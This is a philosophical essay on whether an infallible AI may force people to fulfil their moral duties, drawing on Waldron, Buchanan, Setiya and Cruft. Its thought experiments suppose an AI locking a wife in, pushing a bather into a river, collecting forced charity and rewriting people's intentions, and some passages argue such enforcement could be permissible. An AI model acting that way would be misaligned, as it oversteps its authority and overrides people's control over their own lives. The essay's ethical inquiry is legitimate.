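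But the AI would rarely need to make him act. Barry and Øverland assume that the people who force Bill can't save the child themselves, and say that if they could, they would presumably have to. According to the Assistance Principle, which *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* describes as common to many moral theories, anyone who can fulfil important interests without too great a burden has a duty to do so. An AI strong enough to throw a man into a river and control what he does there could usually pull the child out. It would then have no reason to force him, since force is permissible only when necessary. Barry and Øverland have no settled view on whether the AI may make the bather share the burden of the rescue if it could bear that burden itself.

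### From rescue to general need

Weinrib gives a utilitarian reason for enforcing a duty to help only in emergencies. People don't jump into rivers just because they expect to be saved, so enforcing rescue won't make them careless. But if everyone could count on help with ordinary needs, he thinks, many would work less, and those who had to help would keep having to leave their own work. He therefore accepts that courts should not make individuals relieve poverty, and discusses an English case in which a court denied relief to homeless squatters in Southwark, whose situation was desperate but not an extraordinary departure from normal life.

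This reason depends on the effects of forcing people to help, so it is weaker when the enforcer can predict those effects. An AI could tell which people would rely on help to avoid work and which were simply hungry. It could also spread the burden of helping so that nobody had to abandon a career.

Defenders of unenforceable charity often rely on the principle, shared by Grotius, that beneficence concerns what people do with things that are rightfully theirs. On this view, which Valentini sets out, a thief who gives a rich man's money to the poor wrongs the rich man, even if he was wrong to keep it.

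In "Justice and Charity" (1987), Allen Buchanan denied that duties of charity are unenforceable just because they are imperfect and nobody has a right to their performance. Philosophers had tended to treat these three claims as inseparable when contrasting charity with justice. Even if no poor person has a right to a rich man's money, we need a separate argument to show that only rights can justify forcing him to give. Duties of charity don't specify how much to give, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because institutions can set an amount.

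Buchanan also had a positive argument for enforcement. Some charitable aims need many contributors, and people who sincerely want such an aim achieved may still hold back. One may fear that others won't contribute and her gift will be wasted, while another may expect the others to pay without him. Requiring everyone to pay removes both reasons for holding back. People already accept this argument for taxes that fund defence or clean air, and Buchanan thought it could apply to aid for the poor, whether or not they have a right to it.

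Buchanan's argument is weakest when applied to someone who doesn't want the aim achieved. Force helps the hesitant woman do what she wants, but it overrides a miser's wishes. The miser can object that a tax for clean air at least gives him clean air, while forced charity gives him nothing he wants. Buchanan can reply that the miser has a duty to contribute and that many people will suffer if he doesn't, but this leaves open whether others may enforce that duty. The argument shows that the usual reasons for calling charity unenforceable are inadequate, but not that the miser has no complaint.

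### Taxation and outward freedom

Kant's principle of right seems to support the miser, yet Kant thought that a state could tax the wealthy to support the poor. Ripstein reconciles these by considering how property affects people who have none. If all land and food belong to somebody, a destitute woman can't eat or even lie down without someone's permission. Her survival depends on other people's choices, and the state keeps her in that position whenever it removes her from someone's land. A state that enforces property must therefore support her, or it can't claim to protect everyone's freedom.

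On this account, the tax pays to meet a condition on which the rich man may have enforceable property at all. It takes nothing to which he had an unconditional right, and it doesn't enforce his duty to be generous. This answers the thief analogy well. But the account justifies only enough aid to free people from dependence, and it applies most clearly to people whom the same state excludes from property. It doesn't obviously permit anyone to take money for sick people on another continent, or for poor people who are independent but miserable.

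Some Kantians would permit a little more interference for the sake of helping people. One proposal, *reduced separationism*, holds that outward freedom and respect for persons are separate values, and that a state may use force only for the first. Its defenders add that people can give up some of their protection by freely accepting a social rule, much as I can let a friend into my house by inviting her. People who accept a fair and mutually beneficial custom may allow others to break into an empty cabin to escape a bear, or to take hold of someone who needs saving from himself.

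The proposal compares two societies with the same rules about interfering with people in emergencies. In one, the rules grew out of customs that everyone willingly followed. In the other, a minority imposed them on people who obey out of fear. Only the first society respects its members' freedom. An AI could therefore enforce a rule requiring rescue or an aid scheme where people had accepted it, but it could not impose the same rule on a community of committed egoists, even if they ought to help.

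This proposal does not seem to help with the people we most want to force, because a bather who has always rejected the duty to rescue has waived nothing. If we say that he accepted the rule by living among people who follow it, or that he would accept it because it is fair, we are no longer relying on his free acceptance. Defenders of the proposal admit that perfect legitimacy would require everyone's agreement, which no society will achieve.

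### Latitude and the share of 500

Suppose a hundred people can each give up to 1,000, and treating a village for a disease costs 50,000. It would be wrong to leave the villagers untreated, but no one owes any particular sum. Fifty people could cover the cost by giving 1,000 each, or all hundred could give 500. An AI works out that 500 each would be a fair division. Does each person then owe 500, and may the AI collect it?

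If 500 each was the only fair division, then everyone already owed 500 and didn't know the figure. But in that case they never had the latitude that the example gives them. If several divisions were fair, the AI has found only one of them. A lottery that picked fifty people to pay 1,000 each might be just as fair, and so might letting the most enthusiastic people volunteer to pay more. Calculation then can't show that the hundred already owe 500 each. Somebody has to choose a scheme, much as a country has to choose which side of the road to drive on.

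The hundred could make that choice themselves. If they agree on 500 each, they give up their discretion, as Wolff's rich man does when he promises a beggar a fixed sum. Each then has a definite debt, and the others can complain if he doesn't pay. A legislature could perhaps create the debt by passing a tax. The AI's calculation would be very useful to the hundred or to a legislature, but the ability to calculate the amount doesn't give the AI a legislature's authority.

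Buchanan's argument might give the AI a more direct justification. Suppose the treatment works only if the whole village gets it, so that raising 49,500 achieves nothing. Someone has to coordinate the hundred people, any fair scheme is far better than none, and the AI is available to do it. It may seem pedantic to let people die because nobody has authorised the AI to decide how much each person should contribute.

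But the AI can coordinate them without force. It can propose 500 each, collect pledges, and promise to return the money if the total falls short. People then need not fear that their gift will be wasted, so force is necessary only if too many still refuse. If they refuse because they prefer another fair scheme, the AI could adopt that one. If they reject every scheme that would save the village, they have little ground to object to the AI's choice of scheme, though they can still object, as the miser does, to being forced at all.

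People could keep much of the choice that latitude protected. The AI could let them decide when to pay, and collect nothing until the last moment. But this has to be fair to those who pay early. Suppose twenty people give 1,000 each and the other eighty give nothing. The village still needs 30,000, and if the AI divides that among the eighty, they pay only 375 each and gain by having waited. It could instead collect 500 from each of them, for a total of 40,000, and use the extra 10,000 to refund 500 to each of the twenty. Some of the twenty will probably refuse the refund, because they wanted to give more than their share.

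People also lose some freedom to choose their causes. One woman may want to give her 1,000 to a school instead of the village. The AI could count that as her contribution, as long as not too many others do the same. If sixty people give everything to the school, the remaining forty can raise only 40,000, and the village will be 10,000 short. The AI would then have to redirect some of the money or let the villagers die. Under every version of the scheme, people lose the option to give nothing to anyone. In the original example, fifty people could have given nothing without wronging the village, as long as the others gave enough.

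Without an enforcer, latitude is often harder on conscientious people than it looks. If forty of the hundred people hide their money, the other sixty have to pay about 833 each, instead of 500, to save the village. Some philosophers deny that people have to make up for others' failures, but *Barry and Øverland's defence of a moderate principle of assistance* argues that such failures don't defeat a highly demanding duty to help. Barry and Øverland themselves think that when several bystanders refuse to save a child, others may impose the whole cost on one of them if necessary, though he could then seek compensation from the rest. An AI that nobody could evade would keep everyone's share at 500, which would benefit those who would have paid anyway.

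### How much an enforcer could take

If the village needed 100,000, all hundred people would have to give everything they could, so they would have no latitude about the amount. The real world looks more like this case than the first. Peter Singer compared distant people in severe need to a child drowning in a pond and concluded that affluent people should give away much of what they ordinarily spend on themselves.

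*Give Till It Hurts?* contrasts such extreme claims with "yuppie ethics", on which a few charity events and some coins in a collection bucket are enough. Most people want a position in between. Barry and Øverland suggest that we must prevent something very bad from happening to another person if we can do so with only a moderate sacrifice. In *Barry and Øverland on Singer and assistance-based duties*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2019) argues that they fail to show that this principle is better than more demanding ones.

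The dispute over how much people must give to others matters more if the duty may be enforced, because it then affects how much they keep and not mainly how guilty they should feel. If a woman earns 60,000, needs 20,000 for a decent life, and has a duty to give a tenth of her income, an AI that may enforce that duty can take 6,000. If she must instead give until she would sacrifice something nearly as important as what others gain, the AI might take close to 40,000. It might also make her leave a job she loves for one that pays more, so that she can give more. Enforceable duties may also extend beyond money, since Fabre has argued in later work that the sick can even have a claim to other people's spare body parts.

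If morality demands as much as Singer thinks, and others may enforce everything it demands, then a perfectly moral enforcer could direct most of what we do. Anyone who finds this frightening has to reject one of those two claims. People who accept a demanding morality therefore have a strong reason to want some duties to be unenforceable, but wanting a limit doesn't show that there is one. Singer could reply that the people whose lives donations would save have more to fear from an AI that doesn't force others to give.

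Weinrib argues that a duty of perfect altruism would defeat itself, because if everyone had to drop their own projects to serve other people's, there would be no projects left to serve. This is an objection to an AI that made people devote themselves entirely to each other's ambitions, but not to one that made them pay for other people's food and medicine, which people need whatever their projects are.

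Barry and Øverland's deduction for coercion offers better protection. Losing control of one's working life is a far larger burden than the annoyance of a single push, so *q* would grow as the AI interfered more. On a moderate principle, *q* would reach the ceiling fairly soon. On an extreme principle, the ceiling is so high that the AI could still take a lot even after this deduction.

Emergencies raise a similar problem, even on a moderate principle. Wading into a river to save a drowning child is a small burden, and people seldom have to do it because they seldom come across one. But an AI that knew of every accident could summon the same strong swimmer several times a day. Each rescue would be easy, but together they would take over her life. Limiting the burden of each rescue doesn't prevent this, so she needs a limit on the total, which means she would sometimes be allowed to refuse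 an easy rescue.

Past failures to help can also increase what people owe. Barry and Øverland think that affluent people who put off helping may have to bear more later, because poverty often passes from parents to children and becomes harder to relieve. They would count aid people have already given through taxes toward what they owe. They admit that nobody can calculate the arrears precisely, partly because it is uncertain how much people owed in the first place. An AI that knew what everyone ought to have done wouldn't face that uncertainty. It might ask the rich man for considerably more than his share of this year's need. But it would first have to establish that all his money was rightfully his, and Barry and Øverland doubt we can assume that about affluent people today.

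## The right to do wrong

A rich man who gives nothing away may admit that he is behaving badly and still insist that he has a right to keep his money. People make similar claims about votes, insults and love affairs. In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that such claims can be literally true. If he was correct, the unfaithful wife may have a complaint against an AI that locks her in, even though she ought to stay at home.

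Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, goes through Waldron's examples: a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity, someone who works for an organisation with racist leanings, a campaign worker who manipulates simple-minded voters, and a man who is rude to people in a railway carriage. Each act seems wrong, but it also seems that nobody may stop it.

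### A claim without a permission

A right to do wrong is a claim-right against others' interference with an act that one has a duty not to do. Ori Herstein, in *Defending the right to do wrong* (2012), calls it a right against the enforcement of duty.

A right to do wrong is a claim-right, which concerns what other people may do. People easily confuse it with a permission, which concerns the agent's own conduct. A driver who says "I have a right to park here" usually means that she does nothing wrong by parking. Someone can have a permission without a claim-right, or the reverse. Each of two boxers may land a punch, but neither has a claim that the other stand still. If Waldron is correct, the wife has a claim that nobody stop her from meeting her lover, even though it is wrong for her to do so.

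Her duty to stay at home is consistent with the AI's duty to leave the door unlocked, because the two duties apply to different agents. They would contradict each other only if we added the moral claim that others may always stop a person from doing wrong. Mill believed something like that, but logic doesn't require it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin thought a right to do wrong was absurd. Abraham Lincoln made a similar point against Stephen Douglas in 1858. Douglas wanted the settlers of each territory to decide whether to allow slavery, and Lincoln replied that nobody who admits that slavery is wrong can logically say that people have a right to it. Lincoln was correct that nobody has a right to own slaves, but this is because slaveholders violate other people's rights. It does not follow that people never have a right to do wrong.

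A right to do *anything* wrong would be contradictory. As Wright points out, violating a right is itself wrong, so a right that covered every wrong act would also cover the interference it was supposed to forbid. The AI could lock the door and claim its own right to do wrong. Waldron avoids this problem because he thinks wrong acts sometimes fall under ordinary rights, such as the right to free expression, rather than under a separate right to do wrong.

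The right also doesn't protect people from criticism. Osiel (2019), in *The Right to Do Wrong*, observes that people who use their freedom of speech to offend others can expect outrage. The wife's friends may tell her that she is behaving terribly, and so may the AI. But if the AI threatened to show her messages to everyone she knows, it would be coercing her, even if its criticism was accurate.

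Nor does a legal right, such as the one New Yorkers have to ignore a drowning stranger, show that someone has a moral right.

### Waldron's argument

All this shows only that a right to do wrong is possible. An outline of Waldron's article from Pomona College separates this weaker claim from a stronger one, that given the nature of rights there must be a right to do wrong. His argument for the stronger claim goes roughly like this:

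1. A moral right protects a person's choice across a range of options, and not just one particular act.
2. We protect a range of options because choices within it are important to how people define themselves and direct their lives.
3. In the ranges that matter most, such as politics, speech and personal relationships, some of the options are wrong.
4. If rights left out every wrong option, they would protect choices only where morality is indifferent, and those choices are mostly trivial.
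5. So if rights are to protect the choices that matter, they must sometimes protect wrong acts.

The first premise fits how people usually argue about rights. Someone can defend a man's decision to publish a political pamphlet by pointing out that people may publish political pamphlets. She doesn't have to show that publishing this one is good for him. In support of the fourth premise, Waldron says that morally neutral choices are "least likely to be regarded as an appropriate subject matter for rights". For example, people don't campaign for the right to choose which shoe to put on first.

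But the fourth premise is probably false as stated. Many morally indifferent choices are far from trivial, an objection often associated with William Galston, who replied to Waldron in 1983. People shape their lives by becoming nurses or violinists, or by marrying or staying single, and usually none of these options is wrong.

Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the right to do wrong*, extends the case against Waldron. She argues that even if rights exist to preserve autonomy, they need not protect wrongdoing. People can shape themselves in non-trivial ways by choosing between morally indifferent options, as long as these differ enough in other respects. They can also make morally significant choices and develop their characters, because some permissible acts are morally better than others. For example, a woman who must give a tenth of her income to charity can still decide whether to give a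 third.

Other philosophers, however, side with Waldron. Enoch (2002), in *A right to violate one's duty*, holds that anyone who takes moral rights seriously must accept that they sometimes protect wrong acts. One reason to agree is that a right covering only permissible acts would not limit an AI that stopped only wrong ones. Herstein thinks that people need some protected choice to do wrong in order to live autonomously and decide for themselves what kind of moral agents to be. He offers only a limited defence, accepting that some objections may make these autonomy-based reasons weaker or less common than Waldron supposed.

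Bolinger's reply about character works better for generosity than for fidelity, because a generous person can give well beyond what she must, while a faithful spouse mainly refrains from what she must not do. Having no right to do wrong also differs from having no opportunity to do it. Among human beings, people who lack the right still get plenty of opportunities, because nobody is there to stop them. If an AI stopped every wrong act it had permission to stop, they would lose the opportunities too. Bolinger could still say that the remaining options are enough for an autonomous life, but she would be asking people to give up much more than they do now.

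Wright raises a different objection, to defending a particular wrong act by appeal to a general right. Suppose the right to free expression exists because it helps people direct their own lives. A woman who joins a racist group and shuts out every other point of view probably makes herself less able to do that. Wright asks why others shouldn't look at her case directly and stop her. Waldron describes how people usually justify particular acts by appeal to general rights, but Wright thinks he never shows that they should.

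More options don't always mean more autonomy. As Wright points out, a choice among a huge number of bland political remarks matters less than a single choice about whether to criticise the people in power.

### Votes, speech, money and marriage

Bolinger has to explain why so many people are sure there is a right to do wrong. She thinks their conviction comes from a cautionary principle. Wrongly interfering is riskier than wrongly holding back, so people have a reason to hold back when they might be mistaken. This explains why there *seems* to be a right to do wrong without showing that there is one.

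The principle fits voting well. Suppose a man means to vote for a party that promises to drive a minority out of their homes. If officials could cancel unjust votes like his, they would sooner or later cancel their opponents' votes too. Waldron can add that political choice is among the most important areas of choice, and that a right to vote only for just parties would exclude much of what voters disagree about. Cruft bases the voter's protection on political equality, not on respect for what he has chosen.

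An AI would have little reason to stop a man from voting for a party that wants to expel a minority. If the party won and began the expulsions, the AI could protect the minority then, because the expulsions would violate their rights. Force is permissible only when necessary, and blocking the man's vote would not be necessary to keep the minority in their homes.

Wright thinks the right to free expression probably covers a woman who advocates a racist doctrine, because she is communicating freely and violating nobody's rights. Someone who urges a crowd to burn down a neighbour's house is in a different position, because the neighbour has a right not to have it set on fire.

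In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave two reasons for tolerating mistaken opinions. One is that people who silence an opinion assume that they are infallible. The other is that people who never hear a true belief challenged tend to hold it as a dead dogma and forget the grounds for it. An AI that knew all of morality would escape the first objection, but not the second. If it silenced every racist, other people might no longer be able to explain why racism is wrong. But this second reason protects the racist for the sake of her audience, so it gives her audience, rather than her, grounds to complain if she is silenced.

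This view of stinginess is much older than Waldron. Mautner (1993) finds the basic idea in Francis Hutcheson, who taught philosophy at Glasgow from 1730. Besides perfect and imperfect rights, Hutcheson recognised *external* rights, such as a wealthy miser's right to call in a loan from a poor, hard-working tradesman. The miser does wrong by demanding the money, but Hutcheson thought that letting people resist such demands by force would do more harm than putting up with them.

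Waldron's lottery winner could use the same defence, but that defence depends on what would happen if others stopped him. Appealing to autonomy adds little to his case. If an AI took a tenth of his winnings for a charity of his choice, he could still buy racehorses with the rest and would still be directing his own life. He can object that the money is his, but that objection relies on a theory of property, not on the importance of being free to be stingy.

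Infidelity is the hardest case for Bolinger. Even when the wife and everyone who knows about her affair agree that it is wrong, most people think that nobody may lock her in. A principle about the risk of error doesn't explain this very well, because nobody is in serious doubt. Bolinger could point to other risks, since outsiders know little about a marriage, but the conviction seems to remain even if we suppose that they know everything.

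Waldron's argument fits this case better, because hardly any choice is more personal than the choice of whom to sleep with. But it has a gap too, since the wife may be free to end the marriage first and then do as she likes. Someone who locked her in tonight would be taking away only her chance to have an affair while her husband believes she is faithful, not her control over her intimate life. This narrower choice is less obviously important to defining herself.

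### Why the right does not cover assault

A man about to hit a stranger could describe his act as a choice about what to do with his own body. Few ranges of choice are more important than that, so Waldron's first two premises might seem to protect him.

The right to do wrong does not include a right to hit people, because everyone has to be able to hold such rights at the same time. A right to hit a stranger would include a claim that others, including the stranger, not block the blow, so he would have to let himself be hit. If everyone had this right, nobody would have a secure claim to control their own body, which is what the attacker says he values.

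The right to do wrong seems to protect too little if it ends wherever an act violates somebody else's rights. The wife could then be forced to be faithful, because her husband apparently has a right to the fidelity she promised him. This limit does give the correct results about assault, slavery and incitement, and it still protects the voter and the man in the railway carriage.

A narrower rule would be that the right to do wrong does not cover taking control of what is under another person's authority. The rule excludes the attack, because the attacker decides what happens to the stranger's body. It protects the wife's affair, because she decides what to do with her own body, together with a willing partner, even though she breaks a promise to her husband. Defenders of the rule still have to explain why a loan gives a creditor authority over a debtor's money when a wedding vow gives a husband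 none over his wife's body.

### An enforcer that cannot err

Bolinger's cautionary principle depends on the risk of error. Suppose that interfering with a permissible act is nine times as bad as leaving a wrong act alone, and ignore the costs of the intervention itself. If *p* is the probability that the act is wrong, an official should interfere only when *p* is greater than 9(1 − *p*), or above 0.9. An official who is 80 per cent sure that the act is wrong should therefore hold back. The AI in the scenario always knows whether the act is wrong, so for any wrong act *p* is 1, and the AI would pass this test however much worse wrongful interference was.

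Hutcheson's justification also becomes much weaker. If the AI could tell the cruel creditor from the ordinary one, it could stop the cruel one without encouraging other people to resist their debts. This might still do some harm by making lenders more reluctant to lend, but the miser's right would then depend on how reluctant they became.

Some justifications based on autonomy also have this problem. Wright repairs Waldron's reasoning by claiming that people are fallible and biased, so when they interfere in someone's choices, they are as likely to damage her autonomy as to promote it. He thinks they do better to protect whole classes of important choices, even though this will sometimes protect wrong acts. Wright compares Waldron's approach with rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that produce the most good overall, because they can't reliably work out the effects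 of each act.

An AI that could predict the effects of each act would not need such rules. It might find that the wife's affair would lead to a divorce that left her poor and dependent on others for years, and that locking her in for one night would prevent this. If her right exists only to *promote* her autonomy, the AI could lock her in for the sake of that autonomy.

Wright has another defence that doesn't depend on what the enforcer knows. He starts from the liberal principle that any restriction on a person's freedom must be justifiable to that person. If someone stops a woman from doing something harmless because it is wrong, they can justify this to her only if *she* knows it is wrong. An infallible AI would have to meet this condition too. But it could often do so by explaining why the act is wrong, and once it had convinced her, she would lose her protection. It seems perverse to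 give people less freedom because they are honest with themselves. The wife who already knows she is doing wrong would have no protection to begin with, while someone who had talked himself into thinking his affair was harmless might keep his.

The wife is still protected if the decision is simply hers to make, whether or not she makes it well and whether or not it leaves her more autonomous. We already think about many permissible choices this way. A man's friend may know whom he should marry, but the friend still can't accept a proposal on his behalf, and the man's objection wouldn't depend on the risk of his friend choosing badly.

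A critic can reply that this example involves only permissible options. Perhaps the wife has authority to choose among those, but not to choose something wrong. A defender might answer that if a person's decisions stand only when they are correct, she isn't really making them. An employee has no authority if her manager reverses every decision he disagrees with, even if he is always right. But authority can be real and still have limits. A judge has authority over the length of a sentence, even though a higher court may overturn one that the law doesn't allow.

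The two sides disagree about where her authority ends, and the AI's never being mistaken about what she ought to do doesn't settle that. If her authority includes the choice to be unfaithful, even an infallible AI wrongs her by locking the door, just as a fallible husband would.

If the decision belongs to her, she can also give up some of her protection. Suppose that on Monday she asks the AI to lock the door on Friday, because she knows she will be tempted. If she says nothing more, the AI doesn't wrong her by doing what she asked. But if she tells it on Friday to open the door, it has to know which of her two decisions counts. Most people can withdraw their consent to what others do to them, which suggests that the AI should open the door. But on Monday she might have said that she wanted help against exactly this change of mind.

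## Whether a will contrary to duty deserves any respect

The wife's best defence is that the decision to meet her lover is hers to make, even though it is the wrong decision. That defence assumes that her refusal to stay at home gives other people some reason to leave her alone. Some philosophers think the mere fact that someone has decided to violate a duty gives others no such reason, so any objection to forcing her must have some other basis. If they are right, an AI that could force people to do their duty without otherwise harming them might be able to do so without wronging them.

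### Wrong acts and missing rights

In *What is morality?*, Setiya (2021) takes up the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's question of what we add when we call an act morally wrong, rather than just something a person should not do, such as eating a fourth slice of cake. Anscombe thought that moral vocabulary grew out of a confused response to the ethics of divine command and is literally meaningless. Setiya answers that an act is morally wrong when one should not do it *and* has no right to do it.

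He rejects two more familiar answers. One is that wrong acts are those that warrant blame. But an act warrants blame because it is wrong, so blame can't explain what wrongness is. The other is that an act is wrong when it wrongs another person. Pointless waste seems to be a counterexample, though some philosophers think even waste has a victim.

Setiya explains the missing right with the idea of *simple making*. He pictures a spell, or a form of mind control, that acts on someone's will to make them do something and has no other effects on them or anyone else. If an outsider could use such a spell to stop a person from doing what she should not do, without infringing her rights, then she had no right to do it. Using the spell to stop a man from hitting a stranger would not infringe his rights, but using it to stop a woman from eating the cake would infringe hers, because eating it is her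 own business.

The test has to mention outsiders because people can give each other permission. A man may ask a friend to stop him from drinking too much, and Setiya points out that his request doesn't make it morally wrong for him to drink.

On this definition, no right to do wrong rules out using the spell. If the affair is morally wrong, the wife has no right to it, and an outsider who used the spell would not infringe her rights. She may still have a right against locked doors and threats, because these do more to her than the spell would. Setiya also denies that his view obliges people to prevent wrongdoing whenever they can, so nobody would have to use the spell.

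Setiya (2025), in *What is a Right?*, makes a similar claim about the rights people hold against each other. Normally, a person's lack of consent is a reason not to make them do something. But if a creditor has a claim-right that a debtor pay, the debtor's lack of consent gives the creditor no reason against simply making him pay. Rights are reciprocal in this sense, because the creditor's right to the payment implies that the debtor has no right against the creditor's simply making him pay.

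The view that a refusal to do one's duty deserves no respect seems reasonable when the duty is to repay a loan, but alarming when applied to marriage. On this view, if a husband has a right to his wife's fidelity, her refusal gives him no reason not to use a spell to make her faithful.

### Duties as will-silencing reasons

Cruft thinks such claims are true because of what duties are. On his account, a person has a duty to do something if and only if she has a reason to do it that, by its nature, prevents her contrary will from being in itself a reason for some others not to make her do it. He calls duties "will-silencing reasons".

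When a neighbour decides not to repaint her ugly grey walls, her decision, however silly, is itself a reason for others to leave the walls alone. If she had promised the others on her street that she would repaint, her unwillingness would no longer be such a reason.

Cruft says that the contrary will is *no* reason, which is stronger than saying that other reasons outweigh it. If a man's wish to hit a stranger gave a bystander some reason to stand aside, the bystander would have to weigh that wish against the stranger's injury, and an unusually strong wish might count for a lot. It is more natural to think that the wish doesn't count at all.

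The words "in itself" leave room for other objections to force. A driver's wish to park on a double yellow line gives nobody a reason to let him, but there may be other reasons not to stop him. Similarly, when someone breaks a promise to meet for lunch so that he can rush a neighbour to hospital, others should let him go because the neighbour needs help, not because he has decided to go.

Cruft's definition refers to the nature of the reason to handle cases involving children. Parents may sometimes overrule a child who won't share her sweets, though she has only a reason, not a duty, to share them. Cruft says this is because of the child's immaturity, which has nothing to do with how important sharing is. He also avoids saying that others have permission to make someone do her duty. Permission is the absence of a duty, so defining duty in terms of permission would be circular.

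Cruft defends the account mainly by arguing that it sorts cases its rivals cannot. Some philosophers define a duty by the resentment that people may feel when someone violates it. But people can feel something just like resentment towards the neighbour who won't paint, and Cruft sees no way to tell the two feelings apart without already knowing which of them responds to a duty. Other philosophers say that duties exclude competing considerations from a person's deliberation. But an expert friend's investment advice may do that too, and nobody has a duty to follow it.

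Very small duties are also a problem for that second view. Suppose a man promises to give someone his spare sheet of paper unless doing so causes anyone the slightest inconvenience. He has a duty, but it excludes hardly anything. Cruft's account rightly treats the two cases differently. The investor's decision to ignore the advice deserves some respect because it is his decision. If the man simply refuses to hand over the paper, his refusal gives the other person no reason not to make him do it.

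Victor Tadros made a similar claim in *Wrongs and Crimes* (2016). In Cruft's slightly amended version, an act is wrong because respecting the value that counts decisively against it makes it inappropriate to allow or respect the act as an expression of autonomous agency. For instance, someone who takes the stranger's safety seriously can't also treat the punch as a choice that deserves some deference. Tadros and Setiya are describing moral wrongness, whereas Cruft's account covers duties of every kind, including those created by a parking regulation.

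Cruft presents his view as a correction of Mill, who thought that a person has no ground for complaint when others force him to do his duty. Cruft replies that the person sometimes does, because the force may harm him or damage some wider value. He has no ground for complaint only if the sole objection to the force is that it overrides his will. If a passer-by sprains the bather's wrist while pushing him in to save the child, the bather can complain about the wrist, but not about being forced to act against his decision to stay on the shore.

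### Two kinds of things people ought to do

The instruction "make people do what they ought to do" is ambiguous on this account. Suppose a woman could spend Sunday with her lonely uncle or watch television. She has no duty to visit him, but Cruft allows that mere reasons can add up until an act is what someone should do all things considered. The AI might know that she ought to go in this sense, but making her go would still disrespect her will, even if it used the spell and she enjoyed the visit.

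An AI that may force people to do their duties must therefore leave them free to ignore reasons that aren't duties, including some important ones. Whether an act is a duty can't depend on how much good it would do. A person has a duty to hand over the promised sheet of paper, which does almost no good, but only a reason to visit the uncle, even though the visit might be the best day of his month.

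The AI also can't turn a mere reason into a duty by issuing an order. Cruft thinks people can create duties deliberately, for example by promising or legislating, but only if they have the authority to do so. In his example, the people of a country decide to fund public broadcasting through a licence fee. In a just world, the will of someone who wanted to evade the fee would be subordinate to the will of the people, so his wish to evade it would not deserve respect in itself. An AI that ordered everyone to repaint their grey walls might be right about the walls, but without authority behind the order, the neighbour would still have only a mere reason to repaint.

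The comparison between adults and children is a weaker argument than it looks for letting a superior agent enforce mere reasons as well as duties. The argument is that if parents may overrule a child because she is immature, perhaps an AI may overrule adults, whose judgement is immature next to its own. But Setiya holds that a child who is old enough to respond to reasons has the same sort of rights to autonomy as an adult. A parent who simply stops her from eating more Halloween sweets infringes those rights, though often justifiably. On this view, being less wise than someone else doesn't remove a person's claim to make her own mistakes. The AI would have to justify every infringement, and most adults' foolish choices harm them far less than a small child's can harm her.

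### From the spell to the AI

Cruft's account gives us an argument that the AI may force people to do their duties:

1. If someone has a duty, her refusal to fulfil it is, in itself, no reason for certain others not to make her fulfil it.
2. The AI is one of those others.
3. The AI can make her fulfil it with no bad effect except that it overrides her refusal.
4. So the AI has no reason not to make her fulfil it, and she has no complaint if it does.

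The third step is nearly always false for human enforcers, because their methods are costly and often hurt or frighten people. Human enforcers can therefore accept the first step and still leave many duties unenforced. But a sufficiently capable AI could come close to Setiya's spell, and the case against enforcement would then depend entirely on the remaining objections.

Cruft thinks some objections remain. He discusses them as apparent counterexamples to his account, cases in which people have a duty but others must still let them violate it. He argues that in each case the reason to hold back comes from some value other than respect for the person's will.

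The first case is the vote for an unjust party. Cruft says that if we could make a man vote justly without affecting any other value, we would be permitted to do it. But we can't, because making him vote justly would deny him equal political recognition. No enforcer could avoid this through skill, because the inequality is part of the enforcement rather than a later effect of it.

An AI that corrected *every* unjust vote would still seem to treat voters unequally, even though it applied the same rule to all of them, because it would count some people's decisions and replace the rest. This also suggests that Cruft's explanation is less independent of the voter's will than he intends, since political equality seems to require counting what each person has decided, whether or not they have decided well. Cruft can answer that the voter's complaint is comparative. The voter objects that his will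 counts for less than his neighbour's, and would have no such objection if the country filled its offices by lottery.

Forced charity is harder to rule out on these terms. Drawing on remarks by Setiya, Cruft says the reasons against compelling a wealthy person to give come from the social value of respect for legal property rights. Taking his money would mean disregarding those rights, so nobody can simply make him give.

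But this reason depends on the law. If a legislature authorised the AI to collect a tenth of every large income, the AI would respect legal property by collecting it, and nothing in Cruft's explanation would protect the rich man. If the AI had no such authority, Kant would say that it wronged the rich man by subjecting his choice to its own. Cruft can't say that, because he thinks the rich man's choice to keep what he ought to give deserves no respect in itself. He seems fairly comfortable with this result, since he thinks that duties corresponding to human rights to education and health care are enforceable, although other theorists dispute this.

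Cruft holds that nobody can make a person fulfil duties of fidelity and gratitude, because only an autonomous will can fulfil them. A spell that kept the wife from her lover would produce an imitation of romantic commitment, and one that made someone say thank you would produce an imitation of gratitude.

This doesn't show that it would be wrong for the AI to lock the door, and neither does the earlier objection that locking the wife in wouldn't give her husband the fidelity he wants. Cruft cites Barry and McTernan's remark that complying with duties of fidelity has some good in it even when forced, and he accepts that this might sometimes be a reason to make a person comply. On his account, the wife's wish to go out tonight is not in itself an obstacle to locking her in.

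Cruft could still appeal to the value of romantic love. Just as kept promises would reveal less about friends if an AI enforced them all, faithfulness would reveal less about spouses. But that loss to marriages in general doesn't give the wife much of a complaint tonight, when she isn't offering her husband the faithfulness that the AI would spoil. It also seems to be the wrong complaint, since a woman who finds her front door locked is likely to object that the AI has taken over her evening, not that it has made fidelity less meaningful.

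If the AI can restrain the attacker painlessly and get the bather into the water without hurting him, neither man can object by appealing to anything like political equality or romantic love. The bather loses two minutes and gets wet. Any further complaint would have to be that someone else decided what he would do with his own body, and Cruft rejects that complaint.

### Changing a mind and holding an arm

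Many people will recoil from this argument because of the spell. Suppose the AI can stop the attacker instantly and painlessly, either by holding his arm or by erasing his intention to strike. Most of us would much rather it held his arm. But if his will to strike deserves no respect, and both methods merely override that will, it is hard to see why erasing his intention should be worse.

A defender can first say that the spell only serves to isolate a question, much as a physics problem may ignore friction. In real life, interfering with someone's mind would probably affect his memory or later thinking, so it wouldn't count as simple making. This is a good answer when the enforcers are human, but it is less reassuring about an AI that might be able to change a single intention and leave everything else as it was.

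A better reply is that altering a mind is bad apart from its effects. Cruft defines simple making so that overriding the person's will is its only bad side effect, and he counts as side effects the bad things that the intervention *constitutes* as well as those it causes. If people have a separate claim against having their intentions rewritten, an AI that rewrites them does more than override a refusal, and the third step of the argument is false.

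But this reply may prove too much. People also have claims over their bodies, so holding a man's arm might raise a moral objection of its own. Anyone who forces another person has to act on his mind, body, property or options. If acting on any of these always raises a further objection, there are no cases of simply making someone do something, and the argument never applies.

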